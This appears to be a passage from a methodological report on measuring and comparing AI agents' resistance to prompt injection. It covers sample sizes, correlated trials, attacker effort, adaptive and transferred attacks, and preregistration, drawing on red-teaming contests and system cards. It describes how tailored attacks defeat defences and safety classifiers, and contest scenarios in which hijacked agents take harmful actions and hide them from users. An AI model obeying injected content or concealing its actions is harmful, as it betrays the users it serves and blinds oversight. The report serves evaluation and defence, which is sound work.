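The second half of that finding follows from how many failures each rate predicts. In the 1% case, the elevated rate predicts about five failures and the acceptable rate between two and three, so a single failure is evidence of safety, and zero failures is stronger evidence. Below the crossing point, a single failure is evidence for the elevated rate, while zero failures is still evidence of safety. But a single failure can at most double the odds of the elevated rate, because the acceptable rate also allows for some failures.

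A test can be large enough to support a claim about one system but too small to compare two. Zero successes on AdvBench's 520 prompts cuts the odds of a 1% rate about 14-fold. Kaur estimates that comparing two models on the same prompts has only a 22.6% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 0.5%. An 80% chance would require about 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test.

### Tests that need few trials

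Many trials are needed because safe and unsafe systems behave so similarly on any one prompt. If a single prompt causes harm 0.1% of the time in an unsafe system and 0.05% of the time in a safe one, both will nearly always pass. Kaur generalises the formula by replacing the two harm rates with q₁, the chance that a testing procedure succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against a safe one.

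Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. The passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much. If the team fails in two independent trials, the odds fall 81-fold.

If the team instead broke safe systems 85% of the time, one failure would cut the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5, and five failures would cut them by less than one failure by the more discriminating team. Both teams break unsafe systems 90% of the time, so an attack success rate alone does not show how strongly a team's failure suggests that a system is safe.

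Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a system the tester already knows is vulnerable. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such systems but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. Claude Opus 4.7, the model used to develop the attacks, was an obvious candidate for the August comparison, but Anthropic does not report how often the attacks worked on it. Codex's 137 successful attacks in Full Access mode show that the scenarios can work against some agent, but not how often they would catch a vulnerable version of Claude.

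Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptably safe. Kaur's rates of 90%, 85% and 10% are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real team.

### Are the trials independent?

Kaur's results assume that trials are approximately independent. Repeated runs of one scenario are unlikely to be independent, given the correlations that Mustahsan and colleagues measured. Kaur acknowledges this and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution whose spread depends on ρ. The table applies this model to 0 successes in 72 scenarios of ten runs each.

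| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Upper 95% bound on the success rate | Reduction in the odds of a 1% rate against 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 (independent) | 0.4% | 38-fold |
| ρ = 0.5 | 1.4% | 2.9-fold |
| ρ = 1 (runs always agree) | 4.1% | 1.4-fold |

The same clean result can therefore be strong evidence or almost none. For the middle row, dividing 720 by the design effect gives 131 attempts, and applying the rule of three to those would give a bound of 2.3%, well above the model's 1.4%. Kaur warns against this shortcut because an effective sample size is not a count of real trials. A tester can't estimate ρ from a clean result, since every run had the same outcome, but the results for Codex on the same scenarios would offer a rough guide to its value.

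The number of trials is easy to miscount when attackers adapt. If an expert tries a hundred variations, each informed by the last, Kaur counts this as one trial. A second trial must start over with a different person or random seed and no information from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting each variation as a separate trial.

### What a small study can show

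Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had three models attack one another in 21 scenarios. They ran five attempts ("battles") of up to 15 rounds each for every combination of scenario, attacker and defender. Of the 189 combinations, 148 had no successes. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 of 5 runs from 0% to 43%, so zero successes in one combination is very weak evidence that the defender is secure.

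The researchers later ran 20 new battles for every combination in three of the scenarios. In those scenarios, 19 combinations had shown no successes in five earlier battles, and six of them had at least one success in the new battles.

Pooling the combinations gives more precise results but still does not show which of the two best defenders is more secure. Attacks succeeded in 25 of 315 battles against Claude Opus 4.6 and 30 of 315 against GPT-5.4 (p = 0.57). If those were the true rates, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 5,000 independent battles against each model.

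Large differences in particular scenarios persisted in a larger follow-up. In one scenario, where the defender had to protect a previous user's password, attackers first beat Opus in 9 of 15 battles and each of the other two models in 1 of 15. In the follow-up, they beat Opus in 30 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. In another scenario, with a forged message claiming authority, attackers beat Gemini in 26 of 60 battles and the other two models only once in total. Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios after seeing the first results, so the scenarios are a poor guide to how the models compare overall. But the follow-up used new battles, so it is good evidence of how the models compare in these scenarios.

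Some of the zeros also depended on the scoring rule. In a scenario about confidential vendor assessments, the main rule counted no successes in 15 battles against Opus, while a broader rule that covered the whole output counted 11. Some of those 11 were only repetitions of text the attacker had supplied.

A small study is better suited to proving that an attack exists. One confirmed success disproves a claim that a configuration cannot be hijacked, however many other attempts fail. Kaur puts the likelihood ratio of a reproduced success at 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false positive. If that chance were 5%, a reproduced success would raise the odds that the attack is possible 20-fold. An existence proof therefore needs careful verification more than a large sample, and replaying the attack is a good start. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks three times each against the same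 model, and 67% of the replays succeeded.

Measuring how often an attack works takes many more runs than showing that it can work. If Rehberger's handful of runs was five, a success rate of 60% would have a confidence interval of 23% to 88%, and a rate of 80% would have one of 38% to 96%. Those runs show that auto mode had a weakness, but they give only a vague idea of how reliable the attack was.

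### Claims that a cheaper configuration is no less secure

A developer may want to switch to a cheaper configuration, such as one with a smaller model or fewer checks, and claim that it is no less secure. Finding no significant difference does not establish this, because a test with too few attempts will usually miss a difference even if there is one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a non-inferiority test instead. The developer declares a margin, the largest acceptable increase in the attack success rate, and then calculates a confidence interval for the increase. The claim holds if the whole interval lies below the margin.

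Drug trials use this method for treatments that are easier or cheaper to give. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia, with a margin of 8 percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the researchers accepted the treatment as non-inferior. In agent security, a margin of 8 points would allow the attack success rate to rise from 1% to 9%. The European Medicines Agency says no single rule for choosing the margin covers every clinical situation, and it asks for both clinical and statistical reasons for the choice.

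If both configurations have a true attack success rate of 2%, it takes about 3,100 independent attempts against each to show with 80% power that the cheaper one's rate is less than 1 percentage point higher. Halving that margin to 0.5 points quadruples the number of attempts.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) applies the method to compressed coding models, with a margin of 3 points on 542 tasks. It reports that its verdicts would be the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1, which lets readers see how much the verdicts depend on the margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one, and readers can compare that margin with their own limit. Claimed savings also need evidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) accepts a gain in efficiency only if the outcome is non-inferior and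 the interval for the resource saved excludes zero.

The August data show how such a claim could go wrong. The bypassPermissions configuration uses less computing than auto mode, which needs some for its checks. The upper limit of the interval for extra successes under bypassPermissions was 0.34 points with independent attempts but 1.1 points with ρ = 0.5. With a margin of 1 point, someone who assumed independence could conclude that Claude Code is no less secure without auto mode, even though the interval with ρ = 0.5 exceeds the margin.

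That conclusion would be wrong. In the browser test in the Opus 5 system card, the August attacks were too weak against the Claude models to show what the safeguards do. Drug regulators similarly worry that an insensitive trial can make a worse treatment look equivalent. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes EMA's warning that a study's design, conduct or choice of estimand may cause this problem. A security tester can guard against it by including attacks known to succeed when the safeguard is off.

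## Choosing the attacks and the attacker's budget

More attempts narrow the confidence interval around a success rate, but the rate still applies only to the attacks the tester chose. Stronger attacks on the same configuration can produce a much higher rate. CAISI measured this difference in AgentDojo with an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This Sonnet resisted AgentDojo's ready-made attacks much better than its predecessor did, and the strongest of them succeeded against it 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this particular model. The team developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in Workspace, one of AgentDojo's four environments. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on Workspace tasks the team had set aside, so that rate can't have come from fitting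 the attacks to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the team had developed none of them there. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the environment they are attacking.

A tester who used only the ready-made attacks would not have found this weakness with any sample size. With 1,000 independent attempts, a measured rate of 11% has a 95% interval of about 9% to 13%. A million attempts would only narrow that interval to within a tenth of a point of 11%. CAISI does not say how many people took part in the exercise or how long they worked, so the experiment shows that tailoring the attacks mattered greatly, but not how much effort it took.

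*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences for language models. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Researchers who work on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, had learned this years earlier. Attackers can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it slightly, and leading conferences published many defences against this. Between 2018 and 2020, other researchers retested such defences and regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. They advised that an evaluation is convincing only if the attackers know how the defence works and design their attacks around it. According to Nasr and colleagues, most research on language models has overlooked that advice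 and reuses fixed lists of attacks that worked on older models.

### Three fair designs

A comparison also has to treat both configurations fairly. A tester can do this in three ways, each of which supports a different claim.

| Design | If configuration A has the lower rate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The same fixed attacks for both | A resists this list of attacks better than B | How either does against new attacks |
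| Equal effort spent adapting to each | An attacker with this skill and budget succeeds less often against A | How a stronger attacker would do |
| Attacks transferred from a third system | An attacker who reuses attacks from elsewhere succeeds less often against A | How an attacker who works on A directly would do |

Fixed attacks are easy to rerun and suit a paired analysis, but they stop showing differences once models resist nearly all of them. Anthropic stopped reporting the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It now reports the Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 came first. The 1,130 attacks in that benchmark came from a competition with 28 scenarios and were chosen because they worked on many models. This selection leaves out attacks that exploit a weakness only one model has, so a model with unusual weaknesses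 will look more secure than it is.

The equal-effort design comes closest to measuring what a buyer facing a determined attacker needs to know. Jain, Hartmann and Li used a small version of it, giving each attacking model the same budget against every defender. Equal effort is harder to define for human attackers. An agent at maximum reasoning effort may take longer to respond, so attackers given equal hours would get fewer tries at it than attackers given equal queries. People also improve with practice as they move from one product to the next, so the tester should randomise the order of the products or divide the attackers between them at random. Kaur's counting rule treats a whole search that builds on its own results as a single trial, so one long search per product provides only one trial for each.

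Transferred attacks imitate a criminal who plants one malicious page for all the agents that might read it. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) optimised attacks against a stand-in agent and then ran them on several others. The attacks had a success rate of about 25% even against Claude Code, the most robust of these. The August comparison also used transferred attacks, and none worked on Claude Code in auto mode. The models and tasks differed, but the contrast shows that readers can learn little about an attack's strength from the word "transferred".

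"Adaptive" can be just as vague. Anthropic lists its coding test of Opus 5 under adaptive attackers. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that had been optimised on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models. Shade was therefore adapted to the scenarios but transferred to Opus 5 from those earlier models. Its success rate was much lower against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, but some of the difference might be because Shade was less suited to the newer model, especially if it had been optimised against Opus 4.8. A report should state whether the attacks were adapted to the scenario, the model, the safeguards, or some combination of these.

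### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the red-teaming contest that CAISI helped to analyse, used none of these designs because participants chose which models to attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competed over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Agents used tools in 18 of the scenarios, wrote code in 15 and operated a graphical interface in eight.

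Participants could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They controlled one piece of the material the agent read, and the agent then had one turn to respond. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user.

Published accounts give different numbers of attempts. CAISI reports more than 250,000, the paper's introduction more than 240,000, and Gray Swan's announcement, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), more than 272,000. After removing exact duplicates, the paper counts 271,588 "chats", 67,634 "submissions" and 8,648 successes. A chat is one try at an attack, and a submission is a try that the participant asked the judges to score after seeing the agent's response. The 272,000 figure is therefore the number of chats, rounded up, and CAISI's "more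 than 250,000" is consistent with it. The 240,000 figure may leave out a pilot round. The paper divides successes by chats to get an overall success rate of 3.2%, whereas dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results and Gemini in all 37. The concealment rule widened the gap. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria, such as hiding the action, in roughly half of those. Opus met them in only 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of all attempts. Gemini was about eight times as vulnerable as Opus when only harmful actions are counted, and 17 times as vulnerable under the contest's rules.

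### What unequal attention does to the ranking

Gray Swan took some care to spread attackers evenly across models. It hid the models' names, shuffled the models for each participant, and in effect chose the default model at random. Most models had 130 to 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between the attack success rate against a model and its number of attackers. They conclude that the differences in success rate reflect the models themselves.

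However, the number of attackers is a weak measure of how much attention a model received. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so how much a model was attacked depended heavily on whether they worked on it. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, while the average model received around 20,000. Participants may have moved on because Opus was hard to beat. Fewer attempts reduce the number of scenarios in which somebody eventually succeeds, even if the success rate per attempt stays the same, so the result of 13 out of 37 scenarios probably makes Opus look more secure than it is.

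Where participants direct their attention can also change the rate itself, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks on either of two models succeed 6% of the time in tool-use scenarios and 2% in coding scenarios. If participants spend 30% of their attempts on tool use against one model and 70% against the other, with the rest on coding, the overall rates will be 3.2% and 4.8% even though the models are equally vulnerable. Averaging the scenario rates with equal weights would remove this distortion, but not the effect of better attackers choosing one model over another.

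The gap between Opus and Gemini is far too wide for the mix of scenarios to explain. Gemini's rate was about 15 times Opus's in both tool use (8.9% against 0.6%) and computer use (16.2% against 1.1%). The order of models with similar rates is much less certain, because three models that could not process images skipped the computer-use scenarios, GPT-5.1 joined halfway through, and extended thinking was on for three models and off for the rest.

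Dziemian and colleagues also ran a test that removes the problem of attention. They took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each pair of model and scenario, and tried them on all the models. Opus 4.5 again did best, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the contest, was at 45%, but Nova 1 Premier (51%) and Qwen3 VL (53%) did worse.

This fixed set is also unbalanced, because most of its attacks were written for weak models. Gemini accounts for 344 of them and Opus 4.5 for only 44. Those 44 worked on Opus 4.5 at least half the time when rerun, which implies that the other 2,635 worked on it less than 2% of the time. A tester who had only the attacks written for other models would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was almost immune.

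The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus had success rates of 44% to 81% against the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The success rates in a test of transferred attacks can therefore depend largely on which system the attacks had first beaten.

### Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7

In the August comparison, that system was Claude Opus 4.7. There are reasons to think this could have made Claude look either worse or better than it should.

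Models from the same developer probably share training data and methods, so attacks tuned to Opus 4.7 might have an advantage against Opus 5 that they lack against GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks tend to work best on the model they were written for. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, the replays worked 67% of the time on the original target but only 11.8% of the time on the other two models. Anthropic treats being the source of the attacks as a disadvantage in its Gray Swan benchmark results, where it marks Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable because participants had attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attacks.

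On the other hand, Anthropic had every reason to study how Opus 4.7 failed and to train its successors accordingly, even though it never saw the 72 scenarios. The attacks may therefore have targeted weaknesses that Anthropic had already fixed. CAISI's experiment with the upgraded Sonnet is a close precedent. If Opus 4.7 is more robust than Sol, the Arena's transfer results suggest a further advantage for Claude.

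The two possible biases differ in how large they could be. Attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so a shared family weakness can have added at most 0.09 percentage points to Claude's average. There is no such limit on how much the rate could rise if someone developed attacks against the newer models directly. Rehberger's successful attack on Opus 5 in auto mode was of this kind. Sol's rates would probably rise too, since nobody had tuned the 72 attacks to Sol either. The August test doesn't show which product's rate would rise more.

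The Gray Swan benchmark also supports the ranking for transferred attacks. Its attacks came from a public competition, and a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against Sol. The choice of Opus 4.7 is therefore unlikely to fully explain Claude's lead in August, although the Gray Swan attacks were not tuned to Opus 5 either.

Trajectory Labs could test for the bias by developing a second set of attacks against an older OpenAI model, such as GPT-5.5, and running both sets on both products. If Claude Code did better on both sets, the source of the attacks would be unlikely to explain its advantage. Anthropic could also state whether auto mode was on when the original attacks were developed. If it was off, nobody had tuned the attacks to get past the classifier, and the test of auto mode was easier than it appears.

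### Reporting the attacker's effort

All 13 models in the Arena fell to some attack, so asking whether an agent can be hijacked will rarely separate two products. Asking how much effort it takes often will. Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave this question aside. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they warn that their success rates are not necessarily comparable between defences. Someone choosing between two imperfect products does need to know the price of an attack, and a report can describe it in several ways:

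- Queries: how many times the attackers ran each configuration while developing attacks, listed separately from the scored attempts.
- Time and people: how many attackers worked on each configuration, and for how many hours.
- Money: pay, prizes and the cost of running the models.
- Skill: the attackers' experience or, for an automated attacker, the model and the software around it. In a competition that Jain and colleagues ran, every entrant used the same model, but success rates differed by 23 percentage points between the entrants' attack programs.
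- Knowledge: whether the attackers knew how the defence worked, and whether they could see the model's internal workings, the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs, or only the outputs themselves.
- Feedback: what the attackers learned from each failure, and whether the agent remembered earlier attempts.

Whether attackers can see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies can matter more than the number of attempts. In three of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, attacking models with this history won 13 of 36 battles, while those without it won none of 36, although both had 15 attempts. The defender's memory also mattered in another experiment, where attackers won 31 of 54 battles when the defender started afresh each round and 17 of 54 when it remembered the previous rounds. Reporting only "fifteen attempts" would not distinguish these conditions.

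Chen and colleagues give an unusually full account of effort. They report more than 16,000 hours of work by 17 red-teaming specialists over 20 months, plus $120,000 in model usage fees. That averages about four hours and $31 for each of their 3,876 attack tasks. Finding an attack took less than this, because the totals also cover building more than 50 simulated environments and a set of harmless tasks. Such figures would be more useful for comparisons if papers reported construction and attack development separately.

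Anthropic gives none of this information about how the attacks in the August comparison were developed. It says that the attacks "were optimized against Claude Opus 4.7", which could mean an afternoon of work or several months.

### Success as a curve

A single success rate applies to only one attacker budget. A curve of success against effort shows the rate at every budget up to the largest tested, so readers can find the rate for the attackers they expect. Jain and colleagues' results show how much readers can miss when they see only one point on that curve.

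| Defender | Success within 1 round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

All three models look secure and nearly identical after one round, but after 15 Gemini is clearly less secure than the other two. The overall curve was still rising when the battles reached the experiment's 15-round budget, so the attackers had not reached their limit. Jain and colleagues calculated the one-round figures by rescoring the records of the longer battles, so a tester who keeps such records can draw the curve without running more battles.

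The curve also helps explain why one model can have very different published rates. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% in the Arena. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100 on another Gray Swan benchmark, which is made up of very strong attacks. The Arena's figure averages over everything participants tried, including their early failures, so it is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker with a polished attack can do. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants knew so much about each scenario. That bound is too low if real attackers have better attacks than the average contestant's.

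Evaluators need to choose how they count successes as carefully as how they measure effort. In the Arena, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in a straight line, and Dziemian concludes that more effort always produced more successes. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so participants could reuse a successful attack with small changes. One template accounts for 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models in the curated set. The straight line could come from a steady supply of new ideas or from repeated use of a few old ones. Plotting the number of scenarios in which at least one attack had succeeded would help to distinguish these explanations.

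### Human and automated attackers

For image classifiers, simple programs found attacks far more effectively than any person could. For language models, Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that automated attacks were slow, expensive and unreliable, and that skilled people routinely did better. The models available to act as attackers have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. A capable model may still refuse to write certain attacks, and Jain and colleagues note that such refusals make the defender look stronger.

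Automated attackers are more practical than human ones for comparisons because a tester can give a program exactly the same budget against each product and erase its memory in between, which is impossible with a person. Human attackers also vary widely in skill, and paying enough of them is expensive. But each program tends to find some kinds of weakness and miss others. Jain and colleagues combined the results of three attacking models and got 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model had found. The combined search used three times as many battles, so some of the gain came from the extra effort.

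Anthropic's tests suggest how much a security comparison can depend on the attacker and the setting. In the coding tests without safeguards, Shade succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 8 of 40 scenarios and against Claude Sonnet 5, with extended thinking, in 7. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks by professional red-teamers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios and against Sonnet 5 in 9. Because the setting changed along with the attacker, the human testers may not explain the difference. Still, a buyer who saw only the coding results would have thought the two models were about equally secure.

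A comparison can use programs with equal budgets to provide the curves, and a smaller group of experts, with equal time on each product, to look for weaknesses that the programs missed. In earlier system cards, Anthropic published the results of a bug bounty in which people attacked the latest model directly for rewards. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's system card.

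## Fixing the attacks and the analysis in advance

Comparing two agents involves dozens of decisions, such as which attacks to include, when to stop and what counts as a success. A tester who makes these decisions after seeing some of the results can find a difference between two equally secure products, even without intending to deceive. Preregistration guards against this by having the tester publish or time-stamp a description of the test and the analysis before the first attempt, so that readers can later check whether the report follows it.

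### How honest testers find false differences

Suppose a firm compares two equally secure configurations. It tries five kinds of attack in four environments, with different scenarios in each of the 20 combinations, and tests each combination for a difference at the 5% level. The chance that none of the 20 comparisons shows a significant difference is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false difference is

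1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

False differences are equally likely to favour either product, so a vendor has a 1 − 0.975^20 = 40% chance of at least one false win in 20 comparisons. It could then truthfully announce that its agent is significantly better at resisting, for example, data theft by email. Comparisons that share scenarios are not independent, which usually lowers the chance, but it is still above 5%.

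Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used a real experiment to show that undisclosed choices in collecting and analyzing data can make a false claim statistically significant. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than students who listened to a different song (p = 0.04). Every number was accurate, even though a song can't change anyone's age. The short version of the report mentioned 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for the age of each student's father. It left out 14 more students, a third song, ten other questions and the fact that the researchers had checked the results after about every ten students. Without the adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

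They also simulated experiments with no real effect, usually with 20 observations per group, and counted how often a researcher with some freedom of choice would find at least one significant result. The middle column of the table gives rough equivalents for an agent test, though the exact rates would differ.

| Freedom in the simulation | Equivalent in an agent test | False positives |
|---|---|---|
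| Measure two related outcomes and report either one or their average | Count both hijackings and completed thefts | 9.5% |
| Add ten observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | Write more scenarios if the first batch shows nothing | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or not | Adjust for the type of scenario, or not | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | Run three levels of reasoning effort and report the best pair | 12.6% |
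| All four | All four | 60.7% |

Checking the results repeatedly produces more false positives than extending the sample once. When there is no real effect, a researcher who starts with ten observations per group, tests again after each new one, and stops at a significant result or at 50 per group will find a false effect 22% of the time. Looking early is acceptable if the tester plans for it and uses a stricter significance threshold at each look. For example, with two equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 0.029 at each keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

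Simmons and colleagues mostly blame ambiguity, not dishonesty. In about 30 psychology articles, they found many rules for excluding responses as "too fast", including discarding the fastest 2.5% and discarding anything under 300 milliseconds. Each rule is defensible, so a researcher who wants a particular result can sincerely conclude that the rule producing it is the right one. Agent testers face similar choices about timeouts, partial successes and attempts where the agent hands control back to the user. The success criterion alone can determine the result, as it did when Shaw applied two rules to the same runs.

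Readers of the August post cannot tell which decisions came before the data. Anthropic writes that "On every measure we tested, auto mode matched or outperformed manual review", but gives no list of planned measures to check this against. It also reports that paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If someone chose the cut-off of 50 after looking at the data, the decline may look steeper than it is. In the comparison with Codex, Claude Opus 4.7 was "not in the reported set" of models, which leaves open whether Trajectory Labs tested other models that the post omits. Flexible analysis is unlikely to explain a gap of 42 successes to none, unless a handful of scenarios produced all 42, but selective publication is harder to rule out.

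Simmons and colleagues proposed that researchers fix their stopping rule in advance, list every measure and condition, and report results with and without any exclusions. These steps take little effort. They also suggest using the word "only", as in "participants reported only their age and gender". An agent tester could similarly write "we ran only these four configurations". A tester who left out a configuration would then be making a false statement, which is riskier than an omission. Publishing the data doesn't replace this statement, because a tester can leave the same configuration out of the data.

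Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that this remedy does not reveal tests that are never published. A public registry can reveal them, because anyone can see when a registered test has no report.

### Evidence from psychology and medicine

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 attempts to repeat published psychology studies. Each team registered its protocol publicly and asked the original researchers to review it. Of the original studies, 97% had found a significant effect, compared with 36% of the repeats, and the average effect in the repeats was half as large. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. About 49% of the papers held up when judged by statistical significance, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Across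 13 definitions of a successful replication, the rate ranged from 29% to 75%, so replication rates depend on the success criterion, just as attack success rates do.

These projects show that published findings are often too strong, but they do not measure the effect of registration. Both mainly repeated studies that had reported positive results. Luck had inflated some of those results, so a second attempt would tend to give weaker ones even without registration. For the same reason, the top model on a leaderboard tends to score lower when someone tests it again.

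A study of heart trials comes closer to measuring the effect of registration. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, when none of the researchers registered their trials in advance, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on the main outcome. From 2000 on, when all of them did, 2 of 25 found one. But 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the later trials might have reported a success.

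Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot establish cause. Ordinary heart care had improved by 2000, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. They did rule out the possibility that later trials compared drugs with more effective treatments, since about 60% of trials in each period used a placebo.

Broader samples show a much smaller difference. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 trials published in a single month. Of the registered trials, 52.1% had positive findings, compared with 60.9% of the others. After adjustment for trial size, funding and other features, registered trials were 0.87 times as likely to be positive (95% interval 0.78 to 0.98). For trials registered in advance, the ratio was the same but the interval included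 1.

*Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials within the same meta-analyses, so that the trials addressed similar questions. Treatments looked more effective in trials registered late or not at all, but the difference was not quite significant (ratio of odds ratios 0.81, interval 0.65 to 1.02).

The largest contrast comes from registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results*, by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Even without this comparison, the 96% is implausible. In *Positive result rates in psychology*, Scheel points out that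 it conflicts with the low statistical power of psychology studies. With 50% power, researchers would find a significant effect only half the time even if every hypothesis were true.

Registered reports, however, both fix the analysis in advance and stop journals from rejecting papers for dull results. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier hypotheses. Ordinary preregistration only fixes the analysis, and comparisons of preregistered papers with similar unregistered ones have not always found fewer positive results in the preregistered papers.

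One reason may be that researchers do not follow their plans. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against the trials' protocols or registry entries. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. On average, each paper added 5.4 outcomes without declaring them. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, medicine's reporting checklist for trials, which requires authors to declare such changes.

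Registration dates also need checking. In the sample that Odutayo and colleagues studied, 63% of the registered trials were registered only after they had started. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, which covers 362 trials in gastroenterology and liver disease, the figure was 20%.

These findings are strong evidence that researchers report selectively, but weak evidence about how much registration reduces it, because none of the comparisons assigned registration at random. The case for preregistering agent tests therefore rests more on letting readers check the report against the plan than on any percentage from medicine. Preregistration may be needed even more for agents, because a company can repeat an agent test many times in a week and publish the run it prefers, while a heart trial takes years and so has few unpublished versions.

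### Registering a procedure

Fixing the attacks before an agent test is harder than fixing the drug and dose before a clinical trial, because developers could train against a published list. Even a secret list becomes outdated as models improve. Testers can't list adaptive attacks in advance, because each one depends on how the agent responded to the last.

The tester can still register the procedure that will produce the attacks. This includes the details of the attackers' budget and knowledge that a report should give anyway, and how the tester will recruit any human attackers. Kaur recommends that developers register the kinds of harm, the rates they want to be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before deciding whether to release a model. Kaur's reporting template also includes the unit that counts as one trial. Registering this unit prevents a tester from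 running 12 long searches and later describing them as 1,200 independent trials.

If the plan itself would help a developer prepare, the tester can deposit it with a time stamp and publish it when testing ends.

Red-teamers doing exploratory work can register a plan and still follow up a surprise, provided they label the finding as exploratory or confirm it in new runs. Jain and colleagues did the latter by running new battles in three scenarios that had stood out. A claim that an attack is possible hardly needs registration. Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode, for example, showed a weakness whether or not he had planned the test. Registration is more useful for claims about how often an attack works or which product resists better, because those depend on choices that a plan can fix in advance.

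### Committing to a secret attack set

If part of the test uses a fixed set of attacks, the tester can post a cryptographic hash of the set, as Chu proposed for system prompts. This commits the tester to the attacks without revealing them. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into a 64-character code. There is no publicly known practical way to recover an unknown file from its code or to find two files with the same code. Finding two such files by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts.

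The tester would use the function as follows:

1. Put every scenario and its success criterion in one file, and add a long random number.
2. Calculate the hash and post it with the registration, on a site where the tester cannot change the entry or its date.
3. Run the test.
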